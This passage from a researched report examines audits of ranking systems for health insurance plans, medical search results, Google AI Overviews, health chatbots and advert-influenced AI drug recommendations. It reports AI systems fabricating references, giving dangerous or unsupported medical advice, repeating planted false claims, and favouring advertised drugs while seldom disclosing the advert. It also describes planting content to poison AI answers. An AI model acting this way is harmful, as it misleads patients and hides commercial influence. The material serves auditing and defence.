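People saved $1,898 when the site sorted plans by predicted spending and showed three on the first page, compared with the common design, which sorts by premium and shows ten. Showing fewer plans helped only when the order was good. In the first experiment, people looked at an average of 33 plans when they saw all 40 at once, but only eight when the site showed three first. Even with the cheapest plan at the top, they overpaid by $745, perhaps because the instructions warned them that the order might not be accurate.

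A third experiment showed that a short first page can do harm. Its 1,646 participants made two choices, each from eight plans. When the plans were ordered roughly from worst to best, splitting the list raised the average overpayment from $571 to $912. When the order was random, splitting the list made no significant difference if the best plan was in the first group, but raised overpayment from $457 to $968 if it was not.

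This last result also limits what the other experiments can show. Everyone in a given condition saw the same order, so each row of the table describes only one list. Ranking by predicted spending did almost as well as the ideal order, even though its correlation was only 0.70, probably because good plans happened to land at the top. Another list with the same correlation might have done worse, so an auditor should report what the plans on the first page cost.

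The participants also had a single goal that someone else had set. Real shoppers may care about their doctors or avoiding a large bill, and may not know how much care they will need. Dellaert and colleagues suggest that better designs could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. At their figure of about $1,850 a person, $200 billion would require some 108 million people to choose from lists as bad as the experiment's list ordered by premium. That seems unlikely, because many people get cover through an employer that offers only a few plans. Three of the four authors had links to the industry. Dellaert had sat on the Dutch broker's supervisory board, and Johnson and Baker had been affiliated with Picwell, a company that made software for choosing health plans.

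Insurers also respond to rankings. Dellaert and colleagues report that after the Dutch site began to count quality in its ranking, insurers improved the parts of their plans that affect customer satisfaction. An honest ranking is supposed to encourage genuine changes like these.

### The dispute over comparison-site fees

In Britain, the 2026 debate has been about what comparison sites charge. In June, the head of the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA) told a House of Lords committee that insurers and brokers may pay a site once when a customer clicks on their product and again when the customer buys it. He said the fees take most of a broker's commission (Thomas, 2026, *Price comparison sites double dip 'quite significant' fees*). Representatives of BIBA and the Association of British Insurers also told the committee that the market focuses too much on price and too little on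 whether a policy suits the customer (Roberts, *Price comparison impacting consumer understanding*). Members of both associations pay these fees, and brokers compete with the sites for customers.

The Digital Comparison Association, which represents Confused.com, Compare the Market and Go.Compare, replied in July in its *Written Evidence (CIM0037)*. It argues that insurers would spend more, and charge customers more, if they had to find buyers through advertising, branches and call centres, but it gives no figures for the fees. BIBA called the sites the dominant channel, while the association put their share at about 27 percent of home insurance purchases and 26 percent of travel. The inquiry covered consumer insurance generally, and much of the evidence was about home and travel policies, so it applies only indirectly to health plans.

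High fees and biased rankings are separate problems. If every insurer pays a site £50 per sale, the fee may raise prices, but the site earns the same whichever policy the customer picks. If one insurer pays £50 and another pays £70, the site has a reason to promote the one that pays more, as Trivago did with hotel offers. BIBA complained about how much the sites charge. To find out whether fees affect rank, an auditor would need each insurer's fees as well as the rankings.

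According to the association's evidence, the sites can rank policies by price and features but not by how well they pay claims, which is the reason people buy insurance. The sites' relationship with the customer ends at the sale, and insurers do not give them enough claims data to compare payouts. The association supports publishing this data in a standard form.

The association also complains that insurers now sell many stripped-down versions of their policies, which makes comparison harder. It blames a 2022 rule requiring insurers to quote renewing customers the same price as new ones. The rule may have contributed, but the association has an interest in blaming it, and a list that puts the cheapest policy first would also give insurers a reason to remove cover.

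The Digital Comparison Association is more worried about AI assistants. It warns that they may give incomplete or invented answers without showing the whole market, and that someone who buys through an unregulated foreign assistant could lose access to the UK's financial ombudsman. It wants the UK to regulate all such tools. These concerns are reasonable, though the assistants are also new competitors to the association's members.

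### The US case against three brokers and three insurers

The most detailed public allegations about how payments affect plan recommendations come from a federal case in Massachusetts. The US government is suing three brokers (eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote) and three insurers (Aetna, Humana and Elevance Health, which the court calls Anthem). Andrew Shea, a whistleblower, began the case in 2021 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. *Amended Complaint* (Shea, 2025) alleges that each insurer paid the brokers at least tens of millions of dollars in kickbacks. The government joined part of the case in January 2025 and filed its own complaint that May.

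The allegations cover 2016 to 2021. Medicare capped the commission for each enrolment but let insurers pay brokers separately for other services. The government alleges that the insurers used these separate payments to buy enrolments, and that Humana paid hundreds of millions of dollars, Aetna paid more than $80 million, and Anthem paid GoHealth and eHealth hundreds of millions. *Memorandum and Order* (Casper, 2026), the judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed, quotes several of the alleged deals. Dividing each payment by the number of sales gives the price per enrolment, on top of the normal commission.

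| Insurer and broker | Alleged payment | Sales in return | Payment per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humana and SelectQuote | $742,500 | 4,210 | $176 |
| Humana and GoHealth | $750,000 | 3,000 | $250 |
| Humana and eHealth | $5 million | 25,000 applications | $200 |
| Aetna and SelectQuote | $1.5 million | 7,000 | $214 |

These sales numbers are operating targets, and they conflict with what the brokers told the public. eHealth and GoHealth promised unbiased advice, and SelectQuote promised unbiased comparison shopping.

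The government also alleges that Aetna and Humana made some payments only if the brokers enrolled few disabled people under 65. According to the complaint, the brokers avoided these people's calls, stopped selling to them by phone in some states and switched off online enrolment buttons.

The defendants deny wrongdoing and argue that they made lawful payments for marketing. According to Law360's *United States et al v. eHealth, Inc. et al*, they claim the government is using the lawsuit to impose payment caps it has been unable to impose otherwise. They also argued that the Anti-Kickback Statute, which bans payments for referring people to an "item or service" that a federal health programme pays for, does not cover insurance plans.

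On 25 March 2026, Chief Judge Casper rejected these arguments and dismissed only the unjust enrichment claim, one of eight counts. She held that the purpose of a payment matters more than its label. At this stage a court has to assume the factual allegations are true, so the ruling means the government has described a plausible violation, not that it has proved one. Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Advantage Giants Fail to Escape Broker Kickback Case* (2026) puts the possible damages in the billions of dollars.

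In eHealth's *Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration* (2026), the defendants asked the court to reconsider one point, arguing that a Medicare Advantage plan counts as a federal health programme under the statute and so cannot also be an item that such a programme pays for. Four counts depend on this question, but those about disabled people do not. The United States (2026) opposed the motion on 8 May. In June, the United States (2026) agreed that Shea could drop the claims the government had not joined. By 12 August, when the United States (2026) filed its objections to the defendants' confidentiality rules, the two sides were still arguing over which evidence the public could see.

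Most of the conduct in the ruling concerns how brokers managed their human agents. The brokers allegedly changed agents' bonuses and commissions and set up teams, called pods, to sell one insurer's plans. SelectQuote allegedly projected that its dedicated agents would sell 7,049 Humana policies in 2016 that it would not otherwise have sold.

Fewer of the allegations involve software. One concerns the disabled enrolment buttons. Another is that the brokers added insurer-specific "overrides" to the systems that score incoming calls, which inflated the value of some calls. A call-scoring system is a ranking system, and such an override acts like a weight on payments. These allegations don't establish how the brokers' websites ordered their plans.

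An auditor who tested only those websites could therefore have missed most of the alleged scheme. Paired profiles might have exposed a missing button if one shopper qualified for Medicare by age and the other by disability. Detecting the pods would have required mystery callers or sales data. Suppose an insurer's share of a broker's sales rises from 20 to 35 percent in states where a new payment applies, and from 20 to 22 percent elsewhere. The 13-percentage-point difference between the two increases is evidence that the payment changed what agents sold, provided nothing else changed in those states at the same time.

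While the case continues, Medicare is loosening its rules on selling plans. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Regulators Lighten Agent Sales Rules for 2027* (2026) reports the changes for agents. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, quotes the law firm Crowell & Moring, which represents Humana in the case, calling the changes a "comprehensive rollback" of marketing safeguards.

### Medicare's request for AI plan recommendations

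In February 2026, CMS began looking for AI companies that could help Medicare's 70 million members choose their coverage (Herman, 2026, *The AI 'modernization' project at CMS*). The agency wanted to hear about personalised recommendations, chatbots and voice advisers. According to TechTarget, the recommendations would use people's claims, the bills for their past care. Software would also analyse the quality of every call to Medicare's call centres, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMS RFI Offers View of How AI Could Impact Medicare Experience*.

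CMS's *AI Tools for Medicare Experience Modernization* (2026) was a request for information, with responses due by 31 March. It did not commit the agency to awarding a contract.

The notice's stated aim is to help people "make informed plan choices and maximize their coverage". "Maximize their coverage" could mean several things. A tool that maximised the number of benefits would favour Medicare Advantage plans, many of which offer extras such as dental care. One that maximised the choice of doctors would more often favour traditional Medicare, and one that minimised yearly cost could favour either. CMS would have to choose a target before anyone could test a tool.

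Past claims are also a proxy for future need, and they have the weakness that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the care-management score: they understate the needs of people who went without care. Suppose someone put off a $4,000 treatment last year because of the cost and had only $1,000 in bills. A tool that predicts another $1,000 in bills will recommend plan A from the earlier example, which would cost $4,000 for the year. If the person then has the treatment, plan A will cost $8,000, while plan B would have cost $6,300. The tool would steer people who cannot afford care towards plans that make them pay more for it.

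Patient groups opposed using AI tools to help Medicare beneficiaries make decisions. The Center for Medicare Advocacy objected in its *Statement in Opposition to Using AI-Driven Tools for Medicare Beneficiary Decision-Making* (2026). The Medicare Rights Center told CMS that it was too soon to give AI vendors access to millions of people's personal information, and that there was little evidence that the tools could handle the details of a coverage decision. It also feared that the tools would steer people into Medicare Advantage, and pointed to existing examples of bias towards private plans in official tools and communications. Its *Medicare Rights Urges Beneficiary-Centered Medicare Enrollment Reforms* (2026) called for changes to enrolment that put beneficiaries first.

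CMS had already added AI and data from a private company to its own site. *Updates to the Contract Year 2026 Medicare Plan Finder* describes an AI-powered drug search and new information on which doctors are in each plan's network. The network data come from SunFire Matrix, a company whose platform includes tools for managing enrolment. They fill a serious gap, because the site had no network data before, but judging whether a plan suits a shopper now depends on the accuracy of a directory. The plan with the lowest cost can still be a bad choice if the directory wrongly lists the shopper's doctor as in its network.

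### Tests before use

Before a recommendation tool reaches the public, CMS could test it on past choices:

1. Take a sample of people who chose a plan two years ago, and give the tool only the records that existed when they chose.
2. Save the order it produces, including traditional Medicare with a drug plan and a Medigap policy, which is private insurance for the charges that traditional Medicare leaves to the patient.
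3. Use each person's actual care in the following year to calculate what every option would have cost.
4. Subtract the cost of the cheapest option from the cost of the one the tool listed first.

The average of these differences is the tool's overpayment. It will never reach zero, because no tool can predict accidents, so it is more useful to compare it with the overpayment under the current Plan Finder order and under a simple sort by premium. CMS should calculate it separately for disabled people under 65, people on low incomes and people with few past claims, since a low average could hide a large overpayment in one of these groups. For people who went without care, CMS also needs to estimate what they would have used, or the test will repeat the tool's mistake. The calculation is more reliable for drug plans than for full health cover, because what a plan charges affects people's use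 of doctors and hospitals more than their use of drugs.

A second test checks whether payments influence the ranking. The tester keeps every plan's terms the same, swaps the insurers' names and commissions, and runs the tool again. A tool that ranks on the plans' terms alone should give the same order both times. If none of 3,000 such pairs of runs shows a change, the true rate of change is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A chatbot's ranking can vary even when the input stays the same, so the tester also needs pairs of identical runs to measure that variation.

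The swap, like setting the weight on commission to zero, does not detect any influence that payments had on the training data. The government alleges that GoHealth sold a grossly disproportionate share of Anthem plans, and a model trained on such sales records would learn to recommend Anthem. The vendor should retrain the model without broker sales and show how much the ranking changes. CMS should also ask for the vendor's other contracts and exclude companies that earn money when people enrol in a particular plan.

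When a chatbot recommends plans, testers have to check the conversation as well as the ranked list. They can take a random sample of transcripts and compare each statement about a premium, drug or doctor with the plan's own records. They should also count an omission as an error if it could change the person's choice of plan. One example is failing to mention that a member who leaves traditional Medicare may find it hard to buy a Medigap policy later.

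Unlike these tests, a trial could show whether people end up better off. CMS could randomly offer some people the new tool and others the current Plan Finder, then compare what each group paid over a year, whether they kept their doctors and how often their plans refused to cover treatment. If yearly costs have a standard deviation of $2,000, detecting an average saving of $100 with 80 percent power takes about 6,300 people in each group. If only half the people offered the tool follow its advice, and only they save $100, the average saving is $50 and each group needs about 25,000 people. Medicare is large enough for a trial of that size.

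Plans and prices change every year, so the tests have to continue after launch. Dellaert and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to store what each customer saw, which products were available and what happened afterwards. An auditor could use these records to recalculate last year's overpayment and check whether a new version of the tool had increased it.

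## Rankings of medical information in search engines and AI answers

Medical web pages are harder to judge by results than insurance plans. An auditor can add up what a plan cost someone a year after they bought it, but readers who follow bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad, and the search engine has no record of what happened to them.

Many people now read an AI-written answer instead of a list of pages. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes the most widely used kind, which Google puts at or near the top of its search results. Google's Gemini models write these summaries from indexed web pages and link to their sources. People also ask chatbots directly. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice.

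### From a question to an answer

When someone asks what to eat with pancreatic cancer, the software first retrieves candidate pages that share words or meaning with the question, perhaps a few hundred out of billions. It selects them for relevance, so a page that tells patients to avoid fatty food and one that tells them the opposite may match the question equally well.

A second model puts the candidates in order. Engineers may train it on relevance ratings from paid reviewers, on the results people click or, for videos, on how long people watch. Training on clicks favours pages with appealing titles, because people see the title before they can judge the content. Training on watch time favours long, gripping videos, so an hour-long film about a false cure can outrank a doctor's correct two-minute explanation.

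Search companies also use signals other than clicks. Google has particularly strict criteria for health topics and ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones, as Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) note in *Does the Citation Matter?*. A publisher's reputation is probably a better indication that a page is correct than clicks are, although even a hospital's page can be out of date.

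The system then selects passages as sources for its summary. If it is optimised for direct answers, it may select a page that gives one normal range for a blood test over a page that explains why the range depends on age and sex.

A language model then writes the text. Developers train such models partly by asking people to compare answers and pick the better one. Most people can't check a medical claim, so they may reward an answer for sounding clear and confident. A necessary warning can make an answer less popular by making it longer and less definite. The model also learned medical claims during training, so its text may not come from the selected pages.

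### Scoring correctness separately

The usual measure of a search ranking is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Assessors give each page a gain, such as 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Gains count for less further down the list:

DCG = Σ gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where i is the page's position. Dividing the total by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score from 0 to 1.

A search might return a relevant but false page, then a relevant and correct one, then an irrelevant one. The gains for relevance are 1, 1 and 0, so the DCG is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. No other order scores higher, so the nDCG for relevance is 1.0, and a company that measured only relevance would consider this ranking perfect. The gains for correctness are 0, 1 and 0, which give a DCG of 0.63. Putting the correct page first would give a DCG of 1, so the nDCG for correctness is 0.63.

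Even the correctness score gives false and irrelevant pages the same gain of zero, although a false page is more likely to mislead someone. Averaging the two scores does not help. *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021* (2021) mentions a "convex aggregating measure", a weighted average of scores for different qualities. With equal weights, the example would score 0.82 despite the false page at the top.

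TREC, a series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises, dealt with this in its Health Misinformation Track. Assessors judged pages for usefulness, credibility and correctness, and the organisers used the judgements to make two ideal lists for each question. The helpful list starts with useful, credible pages that give the right answer. The harmful list contains pages that give the wrong answer, starting with those most likely to convince a reader. A ranking's compatibility with either list is based on

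Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × Nᵢ / i,

where Nᵢ is the number of pages that appear in the top i places of both the ranking and the ideal list. The parameter p sets how quickly positions lose importance. Dividing by the ideal list's own total gives a score from 0 to 1. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022), an entrant's report, explains that the track then subtracted harmful compatibility from helpful compatibility. The table applies these measures to three orders of the example's pages, with p = 0.95 and the sum cut off after three places.

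| Order | nDCG, relevance | nDCG, correctness | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, correct, irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| Correct, false, irrelevant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Irrelevant, correct, false | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The first and last orders have the same nDCG for correctness, but the order that puts the false page at the bottom has a much better difference in the last column.

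Subtracting the harmful score from the helpful score treats a unit of harm as equal to a unit of help. This is a value judgement, so an auditor should report both scores. Separate scores also show when a ranking avoids harm by being useless. One run in *DS4DH* scored 0.136 for helpful pages and 0.095 for harmful ones. Another scored 0.006 for helpful pages, with a difference of −0.016, because it found hardly any pages of either kind.

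### Early audits of vaccine content

Around 2020, researchers used automated accounts to study how video and shopping sites ranked false claims about vaccines. In *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) audited YouTube on vaccines and four conspiracy theories. Watching videos that promoted a conspiracy theory led YouTube to recommend more of them. They did not find this effect for vaccines, perhaps because YouTube had already acted on that topic after public criticism.

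The audit from the same year that used a 20-minute gap between queries found that Amazon's default order tended to match the stance of the search, so searches worded against vaccines returned more products hostile to vaccines. The ranking of products with false claims also correlated with customers' ratings. People who already distrust vaccines are likely to buy such books and rate them well, so customer ratings are a poor guide to whether a health book is true.

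Both sites have changed since then. More recent audits of YouTube found no "rabbit holes" leading to extremist content, according to *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026). Those audits concern politics, though, and provide little evidence about health.

### Audits of Google's AI Overviews

In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues submitted 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google from a New York internet address, without logging in (*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, 2025). They took 1,037 of the questions from a public log of Bing searches and made the other 471 by writing positive, negative and neutral versions of 157 yes-or-no questions. Google showed an AI Overview for 84 percent of the questions. Human coders rated 97 percent of the overviews highly relevant,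 so Google did very well on the first measure in the table above.

The researchers compared each overview with the featured snippet on the same page, a passage that Google copies from a single website, rather than with medical evidence. The two were inconsistent on about a third of the 322 pages that had both. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" versus "unsafe", made up only 1.8 percent. Mismatched numbers were far more common, particularly for questions starting with "when", where 57 percent of pairs gave different times or ages. This comparison shows that a reader could be misled, but not which answer is wrong.

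Only 11 percent of the overviews suggested consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this concerning but acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need such advice. A question about when babies first smile, for example, probably doesn't. The researchers also found no evidence that positively worded questions produced more positive overviews.

They also found 157 overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had generated but not shown. Coders rated 16 percent of these as low in relevance, compared with about 1 percent of the visible ones, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. Google therefore filters overviews after generating them. An auditor who sees only the visible page can measure how the whole system performs, but not how often the model generates answers that need to be filtered out.

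Agnoli and colleagues measured correctness more directly. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations OpenAI published to test AI systems. Doctors had written scoring rules for each question. An answer might gain 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, applied the rules. On a sample of 3,000 judgements, it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another.

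Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions and earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They got 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89 percent were for things left out, so the overall score doesn't mean that 62 percent of the information was wrong. The scoring rules were also designed for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews.

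The results for harmful claims are more worrying. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific false or dangerous claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews for those questions made such a claim, or about 13 percent of all the overviews tested. A general check found no factual errors in 93.4 percent of overviews, but 28 percent of those that passed it contained a claim the doctors had warned against. Checking only whether an answer is generally accurate can therefore miss errors that a more specific check would catch. The overviews did better in emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9 percent of the 413 cases.

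### Sources that do not decide the answer

Agnoli and colleagues also compared each overview's sources with the first five ordinary search results for the same question. The overviews cited only 44.4 percent of those results, although they cited 8.5 pages on average when they cited any. They relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government services. The cited pages did only slightly worse on checklists of features such as named authors and declared funding, so the choice of sources alone is unlikely to explain the missing and harmful content.

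The cited pages often did not support the statements attached to them. A classifier judged that they supported 47.1 percent of the statements it could check. It was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 45 to 69). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. Another fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

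Better-supported overviews were not more accurate. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and overviews that cited nothing scored about the same as those with citations. Gemini may have written many answers from what it learned in training and found pages to cite afterwards, or the pages may have been wrong or out of date. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which, because that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search results. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the advice is correct by checking only whether the citations support it.

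HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words, much longer than a typical search. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis on shorter questions, but fewer overviews lacked citations, and support correlated weakly and positively with the clinical score (0.06).

### Google's replies and changes

The audits measured rates, but Google's best-documented changes followed a few examples in the press. On 3 January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*, Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Other charities objected to summaries about psychosis and eating disorders, and to one that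 listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Journalists chose these cases because they looked wrong, so the cases show that serious errors occur but not how often.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of overviews were accurate. It later said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Pulls AI Overviews For Some Health Queries After Accuracy Concerns*, 2026). But an overview can mislead without stating anything false. One gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they depend on age, sex, ethnicity and medicines, which could falsely reassure someone with liver disease.

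By 12 January, Google had removed some AI health summaries (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). It declined to comment on individual removals. Summaries no longer appeared for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", but at first they still appeared for "LFT reference range", which is medical shorthand for the same question (Mathur, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*). To test a correction, an auditor should therefore prepare several rewordings of each question in advance. The auditor should also repeat them over several weeks, because the same search can produce different summaries at different times.

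### Chatbots and tools for clinicians

Chatbots don't usually publish a ranked list of sources or treatments, but an auditor can construct one by asking the same question many times and counting how often each appears. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) did this for mental health with 41 models. Their 35,055 answers named treatments and other forms of help 494,328 times, about 14 times per answer. The models also tended to give higher ratings to the options they recommended most often. This is evidence that their preferences were consistent, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

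Error rates vary widely with the topic and the model. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on 11 questions each about a wrist injury. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no clinical errors, while Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement. The reviewers judged none of the answers potentially harmful. A chatbot that makes no errors in 11 answers could still have a true error rate of up to about 24 percent. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate answers about cancer drugs, but the answers were hard to read and only moderately complete.

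Some chatbots also fabricate references. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, 18 to 50 percent of ChatGPT's references and 10 to 58 percent of DeepSeek's were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions about this skin condition, so it had fewer references that could be fabricated. An auditor should therefore report both how often a chatbot gives references and how many of them exist.

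Doctors have their own tools, and OpenEvidence is the best known in the United States. About 65 percent of US doctors used it in April 2026, according to an NBC News report summarised on SoylentNews. The company judges the product partly by its popularity. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) called doctors' revealed preference "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool". It cited a study in which doctors who could use any resource chose OpenEvidence for 22.3 percent of their responses and all other outside chatbots together for 19.8 percent.

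Doctors are better placed than patients to judge a medical answer, but their preference is still a form of user approval, and it may reflect speed and convenience as well as accuracy. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they opened the cited sources only when a result was unexpected, so they would seldom catch an error that agreed with what they already believed.

Evidence on the tool's accuracy is mixed. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, mentions a favourable study of five cases by the Mayo Clinic, which has invested in the company, and a study in *Nature* that found the tool less effective than general-purpose models on clinical benchmarks. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and benchmark questions may not resemble those doctors ask in practice.

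### When someone plants false content

Anyone who wants to influence an AI answer can publish content for the system to find. If the system retrieves a false page for 10 percent of the relevant questions, selects it as a source in half of those cases, and repeats its false claim in 40 percent of the answers that use it, the claim will appear in 2 percent of answers to those questions (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40). An audit that measures only how often the system repeats the claim after selecting the page would report 40 percent.

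Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that used more than a million prompts to test whether leading language models would pass on false medical claims. The models often repeated false claims that the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. BOL News' *AI tools more likely to provide 'incorrect' medical advice* reports that errors in doctors' discharge notes misled the models more easily than errors in social media posts. Clinical style therefore worked as a proxy for reliability, even though it is easy to imitate.

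An earlier experiment put invented medical terms into questions to see whether chatbots would explain them as if they were real. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, better prompts and built-in safeguards can make the tools safer. Neither experiment measured how often false pages on the open web reach the model. The workshops with search users tested that step with a planted Tylenol page, but they used a non-commercial ranker.

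An owner can test the whole chain without publishing anything false. Engineers can add clearly marked test pages to a private copy of the index, run a fixed set of questions and record how many of the pages remain after each step. They could also use the result to decide where to intervene, because a filter on sources is of little use if the model repeats claims from its training.

### Advertising next to medical answers

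Advertisers can pay to show their content to a model or its users. OpenEvidence is free for doctors and earns its money from adverts, often for drugs and medical devices. *Avvenire* reports that the company expects between $400 million and $500 million from advertisers in 2026.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how adverts affect a model's choice of treatment in a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They ran four experiments with 12 models and 33 medical scenarios, totalling 258,559 queries, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). The models had to recommend one of four named drugs, either with no advert or with a labelled advert for one of the drugs just before the case. They chose the advertised drug 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent when the advert was absent. In four combinations of model and scenario, the share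 rose from zero to 100 percent with the advert.

The adverts influenced choices between acceptable treatments, where a reviewer who checks only medical correctness would find nothing wrong. They did not clearly increase recommendations of inferior drugs or of supplements that lacked evidence. When models chose the advertised drug in open answers, they repeated 52.7 percent of the advert's claims but mentioned the advert only 29.9 percent of the time. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that, in an earlier version of the study, the effect was largest for Google's models and smaller for OpenAI's, while Anthropic's changed little.

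These models received the advert as part of their input. A product can show an advert on the screen without passing it to the model, so the experiment does not establish that OpenEvidence or any other commercial tool favours its advertisers. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, found audits in other fields in which AI systems favoured their owners' products. In consumer health it found only two relevant studies, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering.

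OpenEvidence says it grounds every answer in peer-reviewed literature and that its EvidenceGrade feature shows how strong the cited evidence is. EvidenceGrade would help a doctor notice a recommendation with weak support, but it would not reveal a preference between two drugs that are both supported by good trials, which is where Omar and colleagues found the effect.

Medical journal editors recommend that journals not sell adverts to appear beside editorial content about the same product, as EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* points out. EBSCO, which sells a competing reference tool to hospitals, says that some AI tools do this. Placement matters even if the text of the answer is independent, because a doctor may read the advert and the answer together.

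A company that claims its adverts do not affect its answers could let an auditor test the claim:

1. Clinicians choose cases in which several drugs are equally acceptable.
2. The auditor runs each case with no advert, with an advert for one of the drugs and with an advert for something unrelated, such as a hospital bed.
3. The auditor rotates the advertised drug and compares how often the tool recommends it.
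4. The company provides logs of everything the model received, to confirm whether the advert was included.

The audit needs the unrelated advert because any extra text can change an answer, as the added sentences did in the triage test. Detecting a shift from 35 to 47.6 percent with 80 percent power takes about 240 independent cases in each group, while detecting a shift from 35 to 37 percent takes about 9,000. Repeating 33 cases many times would not give the same information.

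Adverts could also affect later versions of the tool through doctors' feedback, much as commissions can affect a plan ranking trained on past sales. To check this, the company could show no adverts to a random group of doctors, train one copy of the model on their feedback and another on everyone else's, and compare the two copies' recommendations.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier tests of sponsored recommendations on 12 language models. When users briefly asked for a comparison, the preference for sponsored products disappeared in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Asking for a comparison is therefore a useful defence when the products are acceptable, but it depends on users suspecting a preference, and people who are ill or in a hurry may not.

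### Ranking for more than one objective

A search engine that wants both relevant and correct results has to decide how to weigh them. One method gives each page the score

(1 − w) × relevance + w × estimated correctness.

The next table applies it to three pages with different strengths.

| Page | Relevance | Estimated correctness | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question wrongly | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
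| Answers it correctly | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Correct but barely related | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The correct answer ranks first for any w between 0.125 and about 0.83. Below that range the false page ranks first, and above it a true but unhelpful page does.

Entrants in the TREC track faced the same trade-off. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes runs that re-ranked results by a misinformation score, which moved harmful pages towards the bottom. Re-ranking the top 200 pages instead of the top 100 reduced harm further. However, the report suggests that reducing harm and increasing help at the same time would require a better way of combining the scores.

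The estimate of correctness is itself a proxy. *UPV* used four criteria for judging health journalism and concluded that they were probably ineffective for assessing page quality. In the audit of AI Overviews, answers that cited pages with more signs of transparency, such as named authors and dates, were very slightly less accurate. A system that rewarded pages for these signs might mainly encourage websites to add them.

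Ghasemian and colleagues tried writing several objectives into the instructions for language models. They used YouTube's recommendations alongside political videos, with 9,848 sessions based on the viewing histories of 97 people. Three models reordered lists of 30 candidate videos. When the researchers asked only for a good match with a person's history, the recommendations became more relevant but covered a narrower range of political views. Two of the models also ranked conspiratorial or extreme videos higher for people who had watched such videos before.

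Under a second set of instructions, the models had to keep recommendations relevant, broaden the range of topics and views, and demote conspiratorial or extreme content. All three models then placed substantially less of that content near the top. Their lists were less relevant than under the first instructions but still more relevant than YouTube's own order. YouTube may have been pursuing other objectives, so its lower relevance is not surprising.

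The researchers' method for labelling harmful videos was rough, and human reviewers agreed with 62 percent of its flags. The experiment also reordered old lists, so it could not measure whether people would watch the new recommendations. The second set of instructions would need changing for medicine. A wider range of opinions may be valuable in politics, but a person with type 1 diabetes who asks whether they can stop taking insulin needs the correct answer.

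## Scores that sort claims and care for review

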